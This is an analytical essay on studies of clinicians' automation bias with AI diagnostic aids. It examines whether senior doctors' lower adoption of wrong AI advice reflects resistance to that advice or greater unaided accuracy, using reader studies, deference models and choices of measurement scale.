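# Separating experience from baseline accuracy in studies of clinicians' reliance on AI

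## The claim that experience protects against automation bias, and how it is tested

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss something because the aid missed it, when one would have done better alone. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it has since become a concern in medicine, where clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read X-rays, mammograms and other tests. Studies often report that junior doctors follow wrong AI advice more than senior doctors do, and several reviews and clinical papers take this to mean that experience protects against the bias.

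Experience may protect doctors against automation bias. But senior doctors may also be more accurate without the AI, and a doctor who already knows the right answer can easily reject a wrong one. Comparing juniors with seniors without accounting for this baseline accuracy therefore can't separate resistance to advice from diagnostic skill.

### Basic terms

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting a label of "cancer" on a healthy scan. In an omission error, the clinician overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of omission errors in which ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers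 that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its organisers deliberately included a high proportion of AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening.

Definitions of automation bias differ. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, takes its formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe a mental habit of using automated cues in place of careful information seeking. Most experiments with clinicians record answers, so they have to infer the habit by comparing those answers with what the same person would have done alone. If a doctor agrees with a wrong AI but would have got the case wrong anyway, the AI did not cause the error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial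 intelligence use for psychologists*, a clinical psychology paper from May 2026, includes a similar condition when it defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite holding information that contradicts it.

A reader study is an experiment in which several clinicians, called readers, judge a set of cases whose correct answers are known, with or without an aid. Most studies describe their readers by seniority (years in practice, training grade or job title), and this is usually what "experience" refers to. Unaided accuracy, or baseline accuracy, is the share of cases a reader gets right without the AI.

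Unaided accuracy does not always rise with seniority. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments to look for collapsed lungs on 20 chest X-rays. Excluding "not sure" answers, specialists were right 91.9% of the time without the AI, but emergency medicine residents (83.9%) did no better than general practitioners (84.9%). Recent graduates (83.4%) scored slightly higher than doctors with one to three years in practice (80.4%).

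In statistics, a moderator is a characteristic that the size of an effect depends on. The claim that experience protects against automation bias means that seniority moderates the effect of wrong advice, so the same wrong suggestion harms a senior reader's answers less than a junior's.

### Three common designs

In the simplest design, the clinician sees the case and the advice together and gives one answer. The researchers record that answer and whether the advice was right. One such experiment gave chest X-rays with accurate or inaccurate advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the research team's own summary, reports that physicians of every kind were susceptible to incorrect advice, whatever its labelled source, and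 that over-reliance was more pronounced among those with less expertise in the task. But because nobody in this design gives an unaided answer, we cannot know whether an emergency physician who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have given the same answer without it.

Researchers can improve on this by adding a control condition without advice. Goddard's doctoral thesis in health informatics, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), pooled four healthcare studies that did so. Three were about reading electrocardiograms and one was about checking drug orders for infusions. Participants made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%) with erroneous advice and on 172 of 407 (42%) without advice. The risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the erroneous advice did increase errors. But if the control rate is a fair guide to how the advised participants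 would have done alone, nearly four in five of their errors would have happened anyway, and counting every error after wrong advice as automation bias would overstate the bias several times over. When the control group consists of different people, it provides only a group average, not each reader's unaided accuracy.

A second common design has every reader interpret cases with and without AI, in separate sessions. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of these, 67 compared clinicians' diagnostic performance with and without AI, and in 42 of the 67 the clinicians interpreted cases both ways. Researchers typically shuffle the order of cases or use a crossover, in which some readers start with the AI and others without it. They also leave a washout period between sessions so that readers forget the images.

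Separate readings with and without AI measure each reader's unaided and aided accuracy, but they are less informative about single cases. Readers do not always give the same answer when they see the same image twice, so a changed answer might reflect either the AI or ordinary variation in judgment. This variation tends to average out across many cases, but it may not when there are few wrong-advice cases (cases in which the AI's suggestion is incorrect).

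In the remaining design, the reader commits to a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, all in one sitting. The first answers give each reader's unaided accuracy, and comparing the two answers shows whether the reader changed their answer in each case, and in which direction. Goddard considers a change from a correct first answer to an incorrect final one the clearest measure of automation bias because, as the control figure above suggests, a wrong final answer on its own may only repeat a wrong first answer. In four earlier studies with this design, such changes occurred in 6% to 11% of cases.

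This design also has a drawback, because readers who have already searched the whole image alone have done work they might have skipped with an aid. The design is therefore probably better at detecting commission errors than omission errors, at least omission errors that come from looking less carefully.

The design also does not guarantee that a study tests wrong advice. Cırıl and colleagues used a version of it, asking doctors first whether a collapsed lung was present and then, after showing them the AI's annotation, whether they would order a CT scan. They collected 4,620 pairs of answers, enough to compute unaided accuracy by job title and by years in practice. But the AI was correct on all 20 X-rays, so the study shows how doctors at each level respond to good advice without testing whether they would resist bad advice.

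### From the 2011 review to the papers of 2026

The claim that experience protects against automation bias is older than current medical AI, and it was not settled at first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reported the bias in novices and experts alike. A systematic review that Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published online the following year gave experience a larger role. In the version of that review in Goddard's thesis, experience affected the tendency to over-rely on decision support in eight papers.

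Eight papers is a modest base. They cover both general experience and experience with the particular decision support system, and the review drew on fields outside medicine. In this material, users with little experience of the task showed automation bias more often, though experienced users showed it too. Physicians with more experience "may be less reliant" on the system and more likely to recognise incorrect advice. Inexperienced users also gained the most from the systems overall.

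Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In a study of medication management systems, older participants made more errors, and in another experiment people who knew the system well monitored it less closely, apparently because familiarity had made them less attentive. Later readers drew different conclusions from the review. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, cites it in stating that the evidence on experience is conflicting.

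Goddard also suggested that experience might help because experienced clinicians may have more confidence in their own decisions and more complete knowledge to compare the advice against. Greater confidence would affect reliance by making clinicians less willing to defer to the AI. Greater knowledge is diagnostic skill, which should also raise their unaided accuracy. Either would lead senior clinicians to follow wrong advice less often, so we cannot tell from that result alone which one is responsible.

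The thesis then tested the hypothesis that more experienced doctors would rely less on the system and make fewer automation-bias errors. Twenty-six general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios, answering before and after seeing advice that was correct 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 5.2% of the 520 cases. Goddard reports that doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often but did not have a higher rate of automation bias.

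This test is weak, a limitation noted in the thesis. A rate of 5.2% is about 27 harmful changes, or roughly one per doctor, which is too few to correlate reliably with years in practice. The study could easily have missed a real protective effect. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the word "reliance". Junior doctors may change their minds more in response to both good and bad advice. A study that counts only changes of mind would then find a large effect of seniority without showing that senior doctors are better protected from errors.

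The idea also appears in guidance for clinicians. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision making) links automation bias to time pressure and to under-confidence in the clinical task, and gives non-specialists as an example. It describes the opposite tendency in experienced clinicians, who tend to dismiss AI predictions in favour of methods they already trust. If that is right, senior clinicians' apparent protection could partly be a general reluctance to take advice, which would lead them to reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

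By 2026 clinical papers were stating the claim more firmly. In July Cırıl and colleagues wrote that inexperienced readers are the most susceptible to incorrect AI suggestions. Their own study could not have shown this, and for support they cite an experiment on mammograms in Cologne. The same paper argues that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". Its evidence is that specialists' intention to order a CT scan for subtle collapsed lungs rose by 42.6 percentage points after the AI's annotation, more than in any other group. But those annotations were correct, so the rise shows specialists using good advice and does not seem to bear on whether bad advice would mislead them.

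Sánchez restated the claim in October: "Experience attenuated the effect but did not remove it." The evidence is again the Cologne experiment, which had 27 radiologists. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and grades the finding that wrong suggestions harm readers at every level as a "signal", not as demonstrated. The review also credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it reported results separately by experience. But that breakdown doesn't separate seniority from skill, so it can't explain why the groups differed.

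The two 2026 restatements of the claim rest on the same experiment, so neither adds independent support to the other. A looser version of the claim has more evidence behind it. Strong and colleagues cite a synthesis of 52 clinical studies in which the effects of working with AI varied with clinicians' expertise. But that finding concerns performance with AI in general, and clinicians who benefit from an aid to different degrees can still accept its errors equally readily.

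### What the claim has to mean

The claim that experience protects against automation bias is about reliance only if it compares clinicians with the same unaided accuracy. For example, a trainee and a consultant might each get 80% of a certain kind of case right when they work alone. If experience protects against automation bias, the consultant will adopt wrong advice less often than the trainee when both are shown the same wrong advice on cases of that kind.

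In symbols, write P(adopt | s, a) for the probability that a reader of seniority s and unaided accuracy a adopts the AI's answer on a wrong-advice case. The claim about reliance is then

P(adopt | senior, a) < P(adopt | junior, a)

for readers with the same a. The usual comparison between grades leaves a out:

P(adopt | senior) < P(adopt | junior).

Seniors can adopt fewer wrong suggestions than juniors in a comparison that does not control for baseline accuracy, even if seniority makes no difference among equally accurate readers. This would happen if seniors were more accurate on average and more accurate readers of any rank adopted fewer wrong suggestions.

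The distinction matters when a hospital chooses someone to catch its AI's mistakes. If senior readers are better protected against automation bias than equally accurate juniors, the hospital can sensibly choose by rank. If the protection comes from accuracy, the hospital would do better to test its readers without the AI, and it might find that some juniors are safer choices than some consultants.

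Four problems make it hard to support the claim about reliance with the usual data. Senior readers tend to be more accurate without AI, so a difference between grades may reflect confounding by skill. Ceiling effects can hide differences between readers whose scores are already close to the maximum. Many studies have only a few readers at each grade, so one or two unusual people can create or hide a gap between grades. When researchers rank readers by measured scores, regression to the mean makes the lowest scorers tend to improve and the highest tend to decline on the next measurement, even if the AI has no effect.

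## How seniority, unaided accuracy and reliance become confused

Suppose an AI marks a harmless breast cyst as suspicious, and a consultant rates the mammogram correctly while a trainee does not. The consultant may have been more likely to recognise the cyst, with or without the AI. Or both doctors may have recognised it, but the consultant knew which features ruled out cancer and so had better grounds to overrule the AI. Or both may have recognised it and had equally good grounds to overrule the AI, but only the trainee deferred to it.

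Only the last possibility is a protective effect of experience on reliance itself. In the other two, the consultant does better because of diagnostic skill. A study that records only final answers can't distinguish the three.

Goddard's preferred measure counts only harmful switches, which are changes from a correct first answer to an incorrect final one. This deals with part of the problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance in the same way, and adds that we cannot infer anything about reliance when the first decision already matches the AI's. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' diagnoses matched a wrong AI prediction in 93 observations. Only 12 of these were harmful switches, because the diagnosis without the AI had also been wrong in the other 81.

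### The Cologne mammography experiment

The two 2026 papers cite, as evidence that experience is protective, an experiment that recorded only final answers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. They saw a simulated AI's category alongside each mammogram.

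The first 10 mammograms were a training set in which every suggestion was correct. Sánchez says they were meant to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 had a wrong suggestion.

The researchers divided the radiologists into 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced readers. These groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). They differed proportionally more in how long they had been reading mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives averages of 5 months, 13 months and almost 11 years.

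| Group | Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers also scored how far the suggestions shifted each reader's ratings. When the suggested category was too high, this "degree of bias" averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the paper, Dratsch says the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers in particular and was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones.

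The experiment did not measure unaided accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged the lack of a comparison between reading with and without the system as a limitation. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the radiologists met the researchers' own ideal, quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, of producing better reports "than they would without AI".

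The three groups score almost the same with correct advice, but that doesn't show that their unaided accuracy is similar. Correct advice helps weak readers most, because they have the most mistakes to fix. A trainee who would score 50% alone and a consultant who would score 75% could both score near 80% after seeing the right answer.

### What the scores imply

A simple model shows how much depends on the missing measurement. Let p be a reader's unaided accuracy on the wrong-advice cases and q the deference rate, meaning the probability that a reader who disagrees with the AI adopts its answer. To be right in the end, the reader has to start with the right answer and then keep it:

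accuracy on wrong-advice cases = p(1 − q).

The model assumes that wrong advice never leads a reader from a wrong answer to the right one. We can check this assumption with *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), which recorded the disease category clinicians chose before and after they reviewed an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong in 264 assessments. Clinicians were right at first in 102 of these (38.6%) and switched to the AI's category in 24 of the 102. The model therefore predicts a final accuracy of 29.5% (78 of 264), and the study reports 29.9%.

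The Cologne experiment gives only the product of unaided accuracy and the rate at which readers did not defer, so many combinations of the two fit. If all the radiologists would have been right 80% of the time on the 12 cases working alone, inexperienced readers must have deferred 75% of the time (0.80 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20) and very experienced readers 43% of the time (0.80 × 0.57 ≈ 0.455). On this reading, experience strongly reduces deference, but radiologists with about five months of mammography would have to be as accurate alone as colleagues with almost 11 years.

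Alternatively, all the readers may have deferred at the same rate. In that case, the very experienced readers' unaided accuracy on these cases must have been 2.3 times that of the inexperienced readers, for example 80% against 35%. That is a large difference. Even if the very experienced readers would have been perfect alone, the inexperienced readers could have scored at most 44%. Equal deference would also be a little surprising because the inexperienced readers' median ratings on ten-point scales were nine for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

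We cannot choose between these readings from the wrong-advice scores. The scores with correct advice add some information. When the advice is correct, a reader ends up right either by starting right or by starting wrong and deferring, which gives

accuracy on correct-advice cases = p + (1 − p)q.

If p and q are the same for both kinds of case, subtracting the first formula from the second leaves q, the deference rate. The gap between the two scores then gives a deference rate of 60% for inexperienced readers, 57% for moderately experienced readers and 37% for very experienced readers. Their unaided accuracies are 49%, 57% and 72%, respectively.

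| Assumption | p, inexperienced | p, very experienced | q, inexperienced | q, very experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal unaided accuracy of 80% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 43% |
| Equal deference | 35% | 80% | 43% | 43% |
| p and q the same with correct and wrong advice | 49% | 72% | 60% | 37% |

I would not put much weight on the exact split in the last row, where skill and deference each explain about half of the difference between the groups. It looks like a sensible compromise, but two equations with two unknowns will fit almost any pair of scores, so a good fit doesn't support the assumption.

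The assumption that readers defer equally to correct and wrong advice is also probably false. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with the AI adopted its category 39.2% of the time when it was right and 30.2% of the time when it was wrong. If the Cologne readers were likewise 1.3 times as likely to defer to correct advice, skill would explain more of the difference between the experience groups. Estimated unaided accuracy would be 40% for inexperienced readers and 69% for very experienced ones, and deference to wrong advice would be 51% and 34%. The estimates would also change if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder or easier than the rest.

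### Deference and the grounds for overruling

Even a direct measurement of q would not show whether a low deference rate came from stubbornness or from a good sense of when one is right. The laryngeal study gives some evidence of the latter, because clinicians seem to have held on to correct answers somewhat more firmly than to incorrect ones. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its category in 23.5% of the assessments they had got right at first, and in 38% (33 of 87) of those where their first answer was also wrong but different from the AI's.

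When a study calculates deference over all disagreements with a wrong AI, more accurate readers would show a lower average rate even if they deferred as often as weaker readers both when their initial answer was right and when it was wrong. This is because they are right more often, and people defend correct answers more firmly.

Responses to correct advice can help distinguish general deference to AI from difficulty judging its advice. A junior who is simply more deferential should accept more wrong advice and reject less correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested middle-ear diagnosis with simulated advice that was 86% accurate. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and also the most likely to keep their own diagnosis when it was right. This looks more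 like difficulty telling good advice from bad, although people who start out wrong more often also have more chances to ignore a useful correction.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to mean being able to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and acting on the distinction. Two readers with the same unaided accuracy can differ in this ability, since one might know better than the other which of their own answers are likely to be wrong. Matching readers on unaided accuracy therefore removes the difference in how often they start out right, but it may leave a difference in how well they can judge when to overrule the AI.

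Some results suggest that deference varies for reasons other than baseline accuracy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports clinicians' accuracy with and without AI on the same cases, all ones where the AI was inaccurate. Without AI, physicians were right 64% of the time and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 68%. With AI, accuracy fell to 58% for physicians and 45% for advanced practice providers. Under the model, physicians deferred about 9% of the time and advanced practice providers about 34%. Lower unaided accuracy cannot explain the advanced practice providers' larger fall, because their unaided accuracy was slightly higher. But the two professions differ in much more than years of practice, and the confidence interval for advanced practice providers' accuracy with AI runs from 22%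 to 70%.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded answers before and after AI feedback, suggests the same. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants. In the model the fall equals p × q, so the students must have deferred more often unless they started out about twice as accurate as the participants as a whole, which seems unlikely. They could still have deferred more because they had weaker grounds for overruling the AI.

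Clinicians can also defer to AI even when they recognise the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for managing the patient. When the AI estimate was misleading but they chose the right category, they still changed the management plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. However, they may have lacked the further knowledge needed to choose a plan.

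### When following the AI is the better choice

Whether a lower deference rate is good depends on how accurate the reader is compared with the AI.

Consider a task with two possible answers. A reader is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. The reader knows both figures but has no other information about the case at hand. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the AI is right and the reader wrong is b(1 − a), and the probability of the reverse is a(1 − b). The reader should follow the AI if

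b(1 − a) > a(1 − b),

which simplifies to b > a. In other words, the reader should follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are.

The independence assumption affects how often the clinician and the AI disagree, but not this threshold. A clinician who always follows the AI scores b, and one who never does scores a, however much their errors overlap with the AI's.

In the Cologne experiment, the purported AI was right on 38 of 50 cases, or 76%. If we treat the task as having only two possible answers, a reader who is 60% accurate unaided would find that the AI was right in 68% of their disagreements. Always deferring to it would raise this reader's accuracy by 16 percentage points. For a reader who is 85% accurate unaided, the AI would be right in only 36% of disagreements, and always deferring would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points.

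Suppose both readers follow the rule and we score them only on cases where the AI is wrong. The weaker reader gets 0% and the stronger one about 85%. This would look like a large difference in automation bias, even though each reader has used the AI in the way that gives them the most correct answers overall. So weaker readers are not necessarily biased just because they defer more to the AI.

The inexperienced readers in the Cologne experiment and the clinicians in the laryngeal study followed a good deal of wrong advice, but would still have done better, on average, by following the AI every time. In the Cologne test set, 28 suggestions were correct and 12 were wrong. Weighting the inexperienced readers' scores on each kind by these counts gives an overall accuracy of about 62%, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. In the laryngeal study, clinicians' accuracy rose from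 about 50% to 57% after they saw the AI's category, while the AI was right in 67% of the assessments.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses this idea to define reliance. It contrasts the common view that accepting wrong advice is always over-reliance with "strategy-graded reliance", under which accepting advice is appropriate if the AI is expected to outperform the person. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring to the AI is clearly a good strategy, even though it will very occasionally lead to an error.

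In practice readers do have other information, especially how sure they are about a particular case, so the rule applies case by case. A trainee who averages 60% may be almost certain about an obvious fracture, and should overrule a 76% accurate AI that misses it. Deferring to the AI in that case is a mistake even under the rule. To find such mistakes, researchers need to know what the reader thought before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this a basic assumption of its method, which compares actual performance with the best possible combination of the person's own predictions and the AI's.

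Switching from a right answer to a wrong one can still harm the patient, but we need to count helpful switches too before deciding that a reader relies on the AI too much.

### Is skill a confounder or a mediator?

If senior readers are more accurate without AI, whether to adjust for unaided accuracy depends on why seniority and skill are correlated.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can create an association between them even when the cause has no effect. Skill would confound the relationship between seniority and reliance if, for example, hospitals promoted doctors who were already accurate and accurate doctors relied less on the AI. It would be a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect, if years of practice made doctors more accurate and this accuracy led them to rely less on the AI. Both probably happen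 to some extent.

Suppose that, regardless of rank, accurate readers adopt wrong advice 20% of the time and less accurate readers adopt it 60% of the time. If 80% of consultants but only 40% of trainees are accurate readers, consultants will adopt wrong advice 28% of the time and trainees 44%. This is a difference of 16 percentage points between the ranks, even though consultants and trainees of the same accuracy adopt wrong advice equally often.

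If practice made the consultants accurate, experience reduced their adoption of wrong advice by 16 points, and adjusting for skill removes that entire effect from the estimate. If the hospital instead promoted people who were accurate from the start, experience had no effect on it. Both histories produce the same figures, so researchers cannot use a single survey of current staff to determine which one happened.

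| Question | Estimate that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Which of our current staff adopt wrong advice less? | The difference between ranks, without adjustment |
| Does gaining experience make a doctor adopt less wrong advice? | The total effect of experience, adjusted for ability before training but not for skill gained in practice |
| Do experienced doctors adopt less wrong advice than equally accurate juniors? | The difference between ranks, adjusted for unaided accuracy |

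In the strict sense, the claim that experience protects against automation bias means that experienced clinicians are less prone to it than less experienced clinicians with the same unaided accuracy. Someone planning medical training may care more about whether experience reduces the bias overall, since it matters little to them whether practice works by building skill or by changing attitudes to advice. With data on unaided accuracy, researchers can use one model to estimate how much of the association between experience and automation bias is explained by skill and how much is not.

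Adjusting for unaided accuracy can introduce a bias of its own. A trainee who is as accurate as a consultant, despite much less practice, may be unusually talented or careful. If careful people are also more likely to check the AI's advice, the adjusted estimate will understate how much experience protects against over-reliance.

Controlling for confidence raises the same question as controlling for skill. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that professional experience and self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) were both associated with less dependence on the AI. If experience raises self-efficacy, controlling for self-efficacy will remove part of the effect of experience.

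Adjusting for experience itself makes sense when a study is about something else. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography pilot, tested explanations and attempts to influence readers' attitudes to AI. It treated recent mammography experience as a control variable because radiologists who had recently read many mammograms might spot abnormalities more accurately and quickly, and those differences could obscure the effect of the explanations.

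### An experiment with unaided decisions

Unlike the Cologne experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded decisions made without AI. The researchers recruited 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each clinician read the notes of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, the clinician also had software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers included two cases, named River and Obany, on which the software's suggestion was wrong.

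Without the software, trainees and trained clinicians were about equally accurate (65% and 68%). With wrong advice, none of the four trainees was right, compared with four of the six trained clinicians. These results seem to provide the evidence that the Cologne experiment lacks, because the groups had similar unaided accuracy and only the trainees did much worse when the advice was wrong. Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias, but that experts may rely too much on their own judgment when the software is right.

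The results with correct advice make this interpretation doubtful. Trainees scored 69% with correct advice, only slightly above their unaided 65%. Under the model, these figures would mean that trainees adopted all of the wrong advice but only about a tenth of the correct advice that could have helped them, which seems unlikely. Trained clinicians scored 56% with correct advice, below their unaided 68%, and no deference rate can produce that drop. These results are more likely due to differences between the cases, or to chance in a comparison with only ten wrong-advice decisions.

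The unaided scores also come mostly from other cases. The model depends on how often each group would have been right about River and Obany without the software, but the study breaks down unaided results by training only for River. In that case the order is reversed. Without the software, three of four trainees were right and neither of the two trained clinicians was. With the wrong suggestion, neither of two trainees was right and two of four trained clinicians were. The trainees' fall fits automation bias, but the trained clinicians apparently improved after receiving wrong advice. Each condition had different people, so the improvement may only mean that the software group happened to include better diagnosticians.

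Another flaw in River's case was that the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, the correct answer. A clinician who noticed it could get the case right without making a diagnosis, so even the unaided score for River is a doubtful measure of skill.

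## Ceiling effects and the choice of measure

Even when researchers measure unaided accuracy well, they must choose how to measure the effect of wrong advice on each group. They can report final accuracy, percentage points lost, the change in odds or the rate of switching. These measures can rank the same readers differently, so the choice may determine whether experience appears protective, irrelevant or harmful.

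### One example, four answers

Suppose two readers do a task with two possible answers and defer to the AI equally. Without the AI, Reader A, a consultant, is right 90% of the time, and Reader B, a trainee, 60%. When either of them disagrees with the AI, they adopt its answer 30% of the time.

Each reader now sees 100 cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, so every correct initial answer conflicts with it. A starts with 90 correct answers, gives up 27 and ends with 63. B starts with 60, gives up 18 and ends with 42. On 100 cases with correct advice, the readers disagree with the AI only where they were initially wrong. A corrects 3 of 10 mistakes and reaches 93%, while B corrects 12 of 40 and reaches 72%.

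| | Reader A | Reader B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 63% | 42% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 27 points | 18 points |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 93% | 72% |
| Gain from correct advice | 3 points | 12 points |
| Deference rate | 30% | 30% |

The two readers defer to the AI at the same rate, but they compare differently on each measure. Experience seems protective when the measure is final accuracy on the wrong-advice cases, because A gets 63% right and B only 42%. A seems more vulnerable when the measure is points lost, and the gains from correct advice make B seem more reliant on the AI.

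Switching from percentage points to odds makes the discrepancy larger. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Wrong advice lowers A's odds from 9 to 1.70, a factor of 5.3, and B's from 1.5 to 0.72, a factor of 2.1. Logistic regression, a standard model for right-or-wrong answers, works with the logarithm of the odds, so with enough such data it would show that wrong advice harms consultants more.

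The right ratio can show that the two readers defer equally. With wrong advice, both keep 70% of their correct answers. The ratio of errors is misleading here, because A's errors rise from 10 to 37 and B's from 40 to 58. Wrong advice nearly quadruples the consultant's errors and raises the trainee's by less than half, although both are equally willing to defer. With correct advice, both readers keep 70% of their errors, and the ratio of correct answers is misleading instead.

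### What to divide switches by

Harmful switches and their opposite, helpful switches, can each happen only in certain cases, and those cases are the right denominator:

harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ correct first answers met by wrong advice

helpful switch rate = helpful switches ÷ wrong first answers met by correct advice.

In the example, the harmful switch rate is 27/90 for A and 18/60 for B, and the helpful switch rate is 3/10 for A and 12/40 for B. All four rates are 30%. Dividing harmful switches by all wrong-advice cases instead gives 27% for A and 18% for B, which brings back the misleading difference.

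Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two existing measures that use these denominators. "Relative AI reliance" is the helpful switch rate. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, which equals one minus the harmful switch rate.

Many studies report a total switching rate, meaning all changes of answer divided by all cases. This rate depends on how often the reader disagreed with the AI in the first place. If the reader is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability b and their errors are independent, then on a two-answer task they disagree with probability

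a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the consultant (A) disagrees with it in 26% of cases and the trainee (B) in 44%. If both switch to the AI's answer in 30% of their disagreements, the consultant switches in 7.8% of all cases and the trainee in 13.2%. The trainee switches about 70% more often only because the trainee is wrong more often and so disagrees with the AI more. If the AI is right half the time, both switch in 15% of cases. If it is right less than half the time, the consultant switches more often.

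The name of a measure does not reliably indicate its denominator. In a survey of earlier metrics, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines the "switch fraction" as switches to the AI's answer divided by initial disagreements, which is a deference rate. Later the paper gives the same name to a measure that is not a deference rate, because it divides by all recommendations.

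### Ceilings, floors and scales

A ceiling effect limits how much accurate readers can gain from correct advice. Suppose reader A misreads 10 of 100 cases and reader B misreads 40. Even if both followed all correct advice, A could gain at most 10 percentage points, while B could gain 40. If senior readers start out more accurate, a small gain is therefore weak evidence that they ignore the AI.

Wrong advice can produce a floor effect, because readers can lose only the correct answers they started with. A group that gets 20% of the wrong-advice cases right unaided cannot lose more than 20 points, even if its members follow the advice every time. Guessing creates another floor. On a two-answer task, someone who knows nothing will score about 50%, and a very hard test can push both trainees and specialists towards that score and hide a real difference in skill.

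These limits are one reason an interaction (a difference between groups in the size of an effect) can appear on one scale but not on another. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. Smoking raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.95% among people without asbestos exposure, and from 0.67% to 4.5% among people with it. The increase was much larger in the asbestos group when measured in percentage points (3.8 against 0.8), but smaller when measured as a ratio (6.7 against 8.6).

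VanderWeele and Knol also show that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios. So if senior readers are more accurate and wrong advice lowers accuracy, seniority will moderate the effect of wrong advice on at least one of these scales, even if nobody's deference depends on rank.

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, explain that rescaling cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which the groups change places, if it keeps scores in the same order. There would be a crossover if, for example, consultants were more accurate than trainees without the AI but less accurate with wrong advice. Readers A and B do not cross over, since A is more accurate throughout. For cases like this, Rohrer and Arslan recommend stating the assumptions behind a scale and showing the results on more than one.

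The best scale depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes a faulty AI would cause needs percentage points. Testing the claim that senior readers are less willing to follow wrong advice requires switch rates with the right denominators, because that claim is about deference.

### General practitioners and prescribing advice

The general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing experiment had between 2 and 40 years of clinical experience. The advice was wrong in 156 of their 520 decisions. The doctors changed their prescriptions 117 times. Of these changes, 68 were helpful, 27 were harmful, and 22 replaced one right answer with another or one wrong answer with another.

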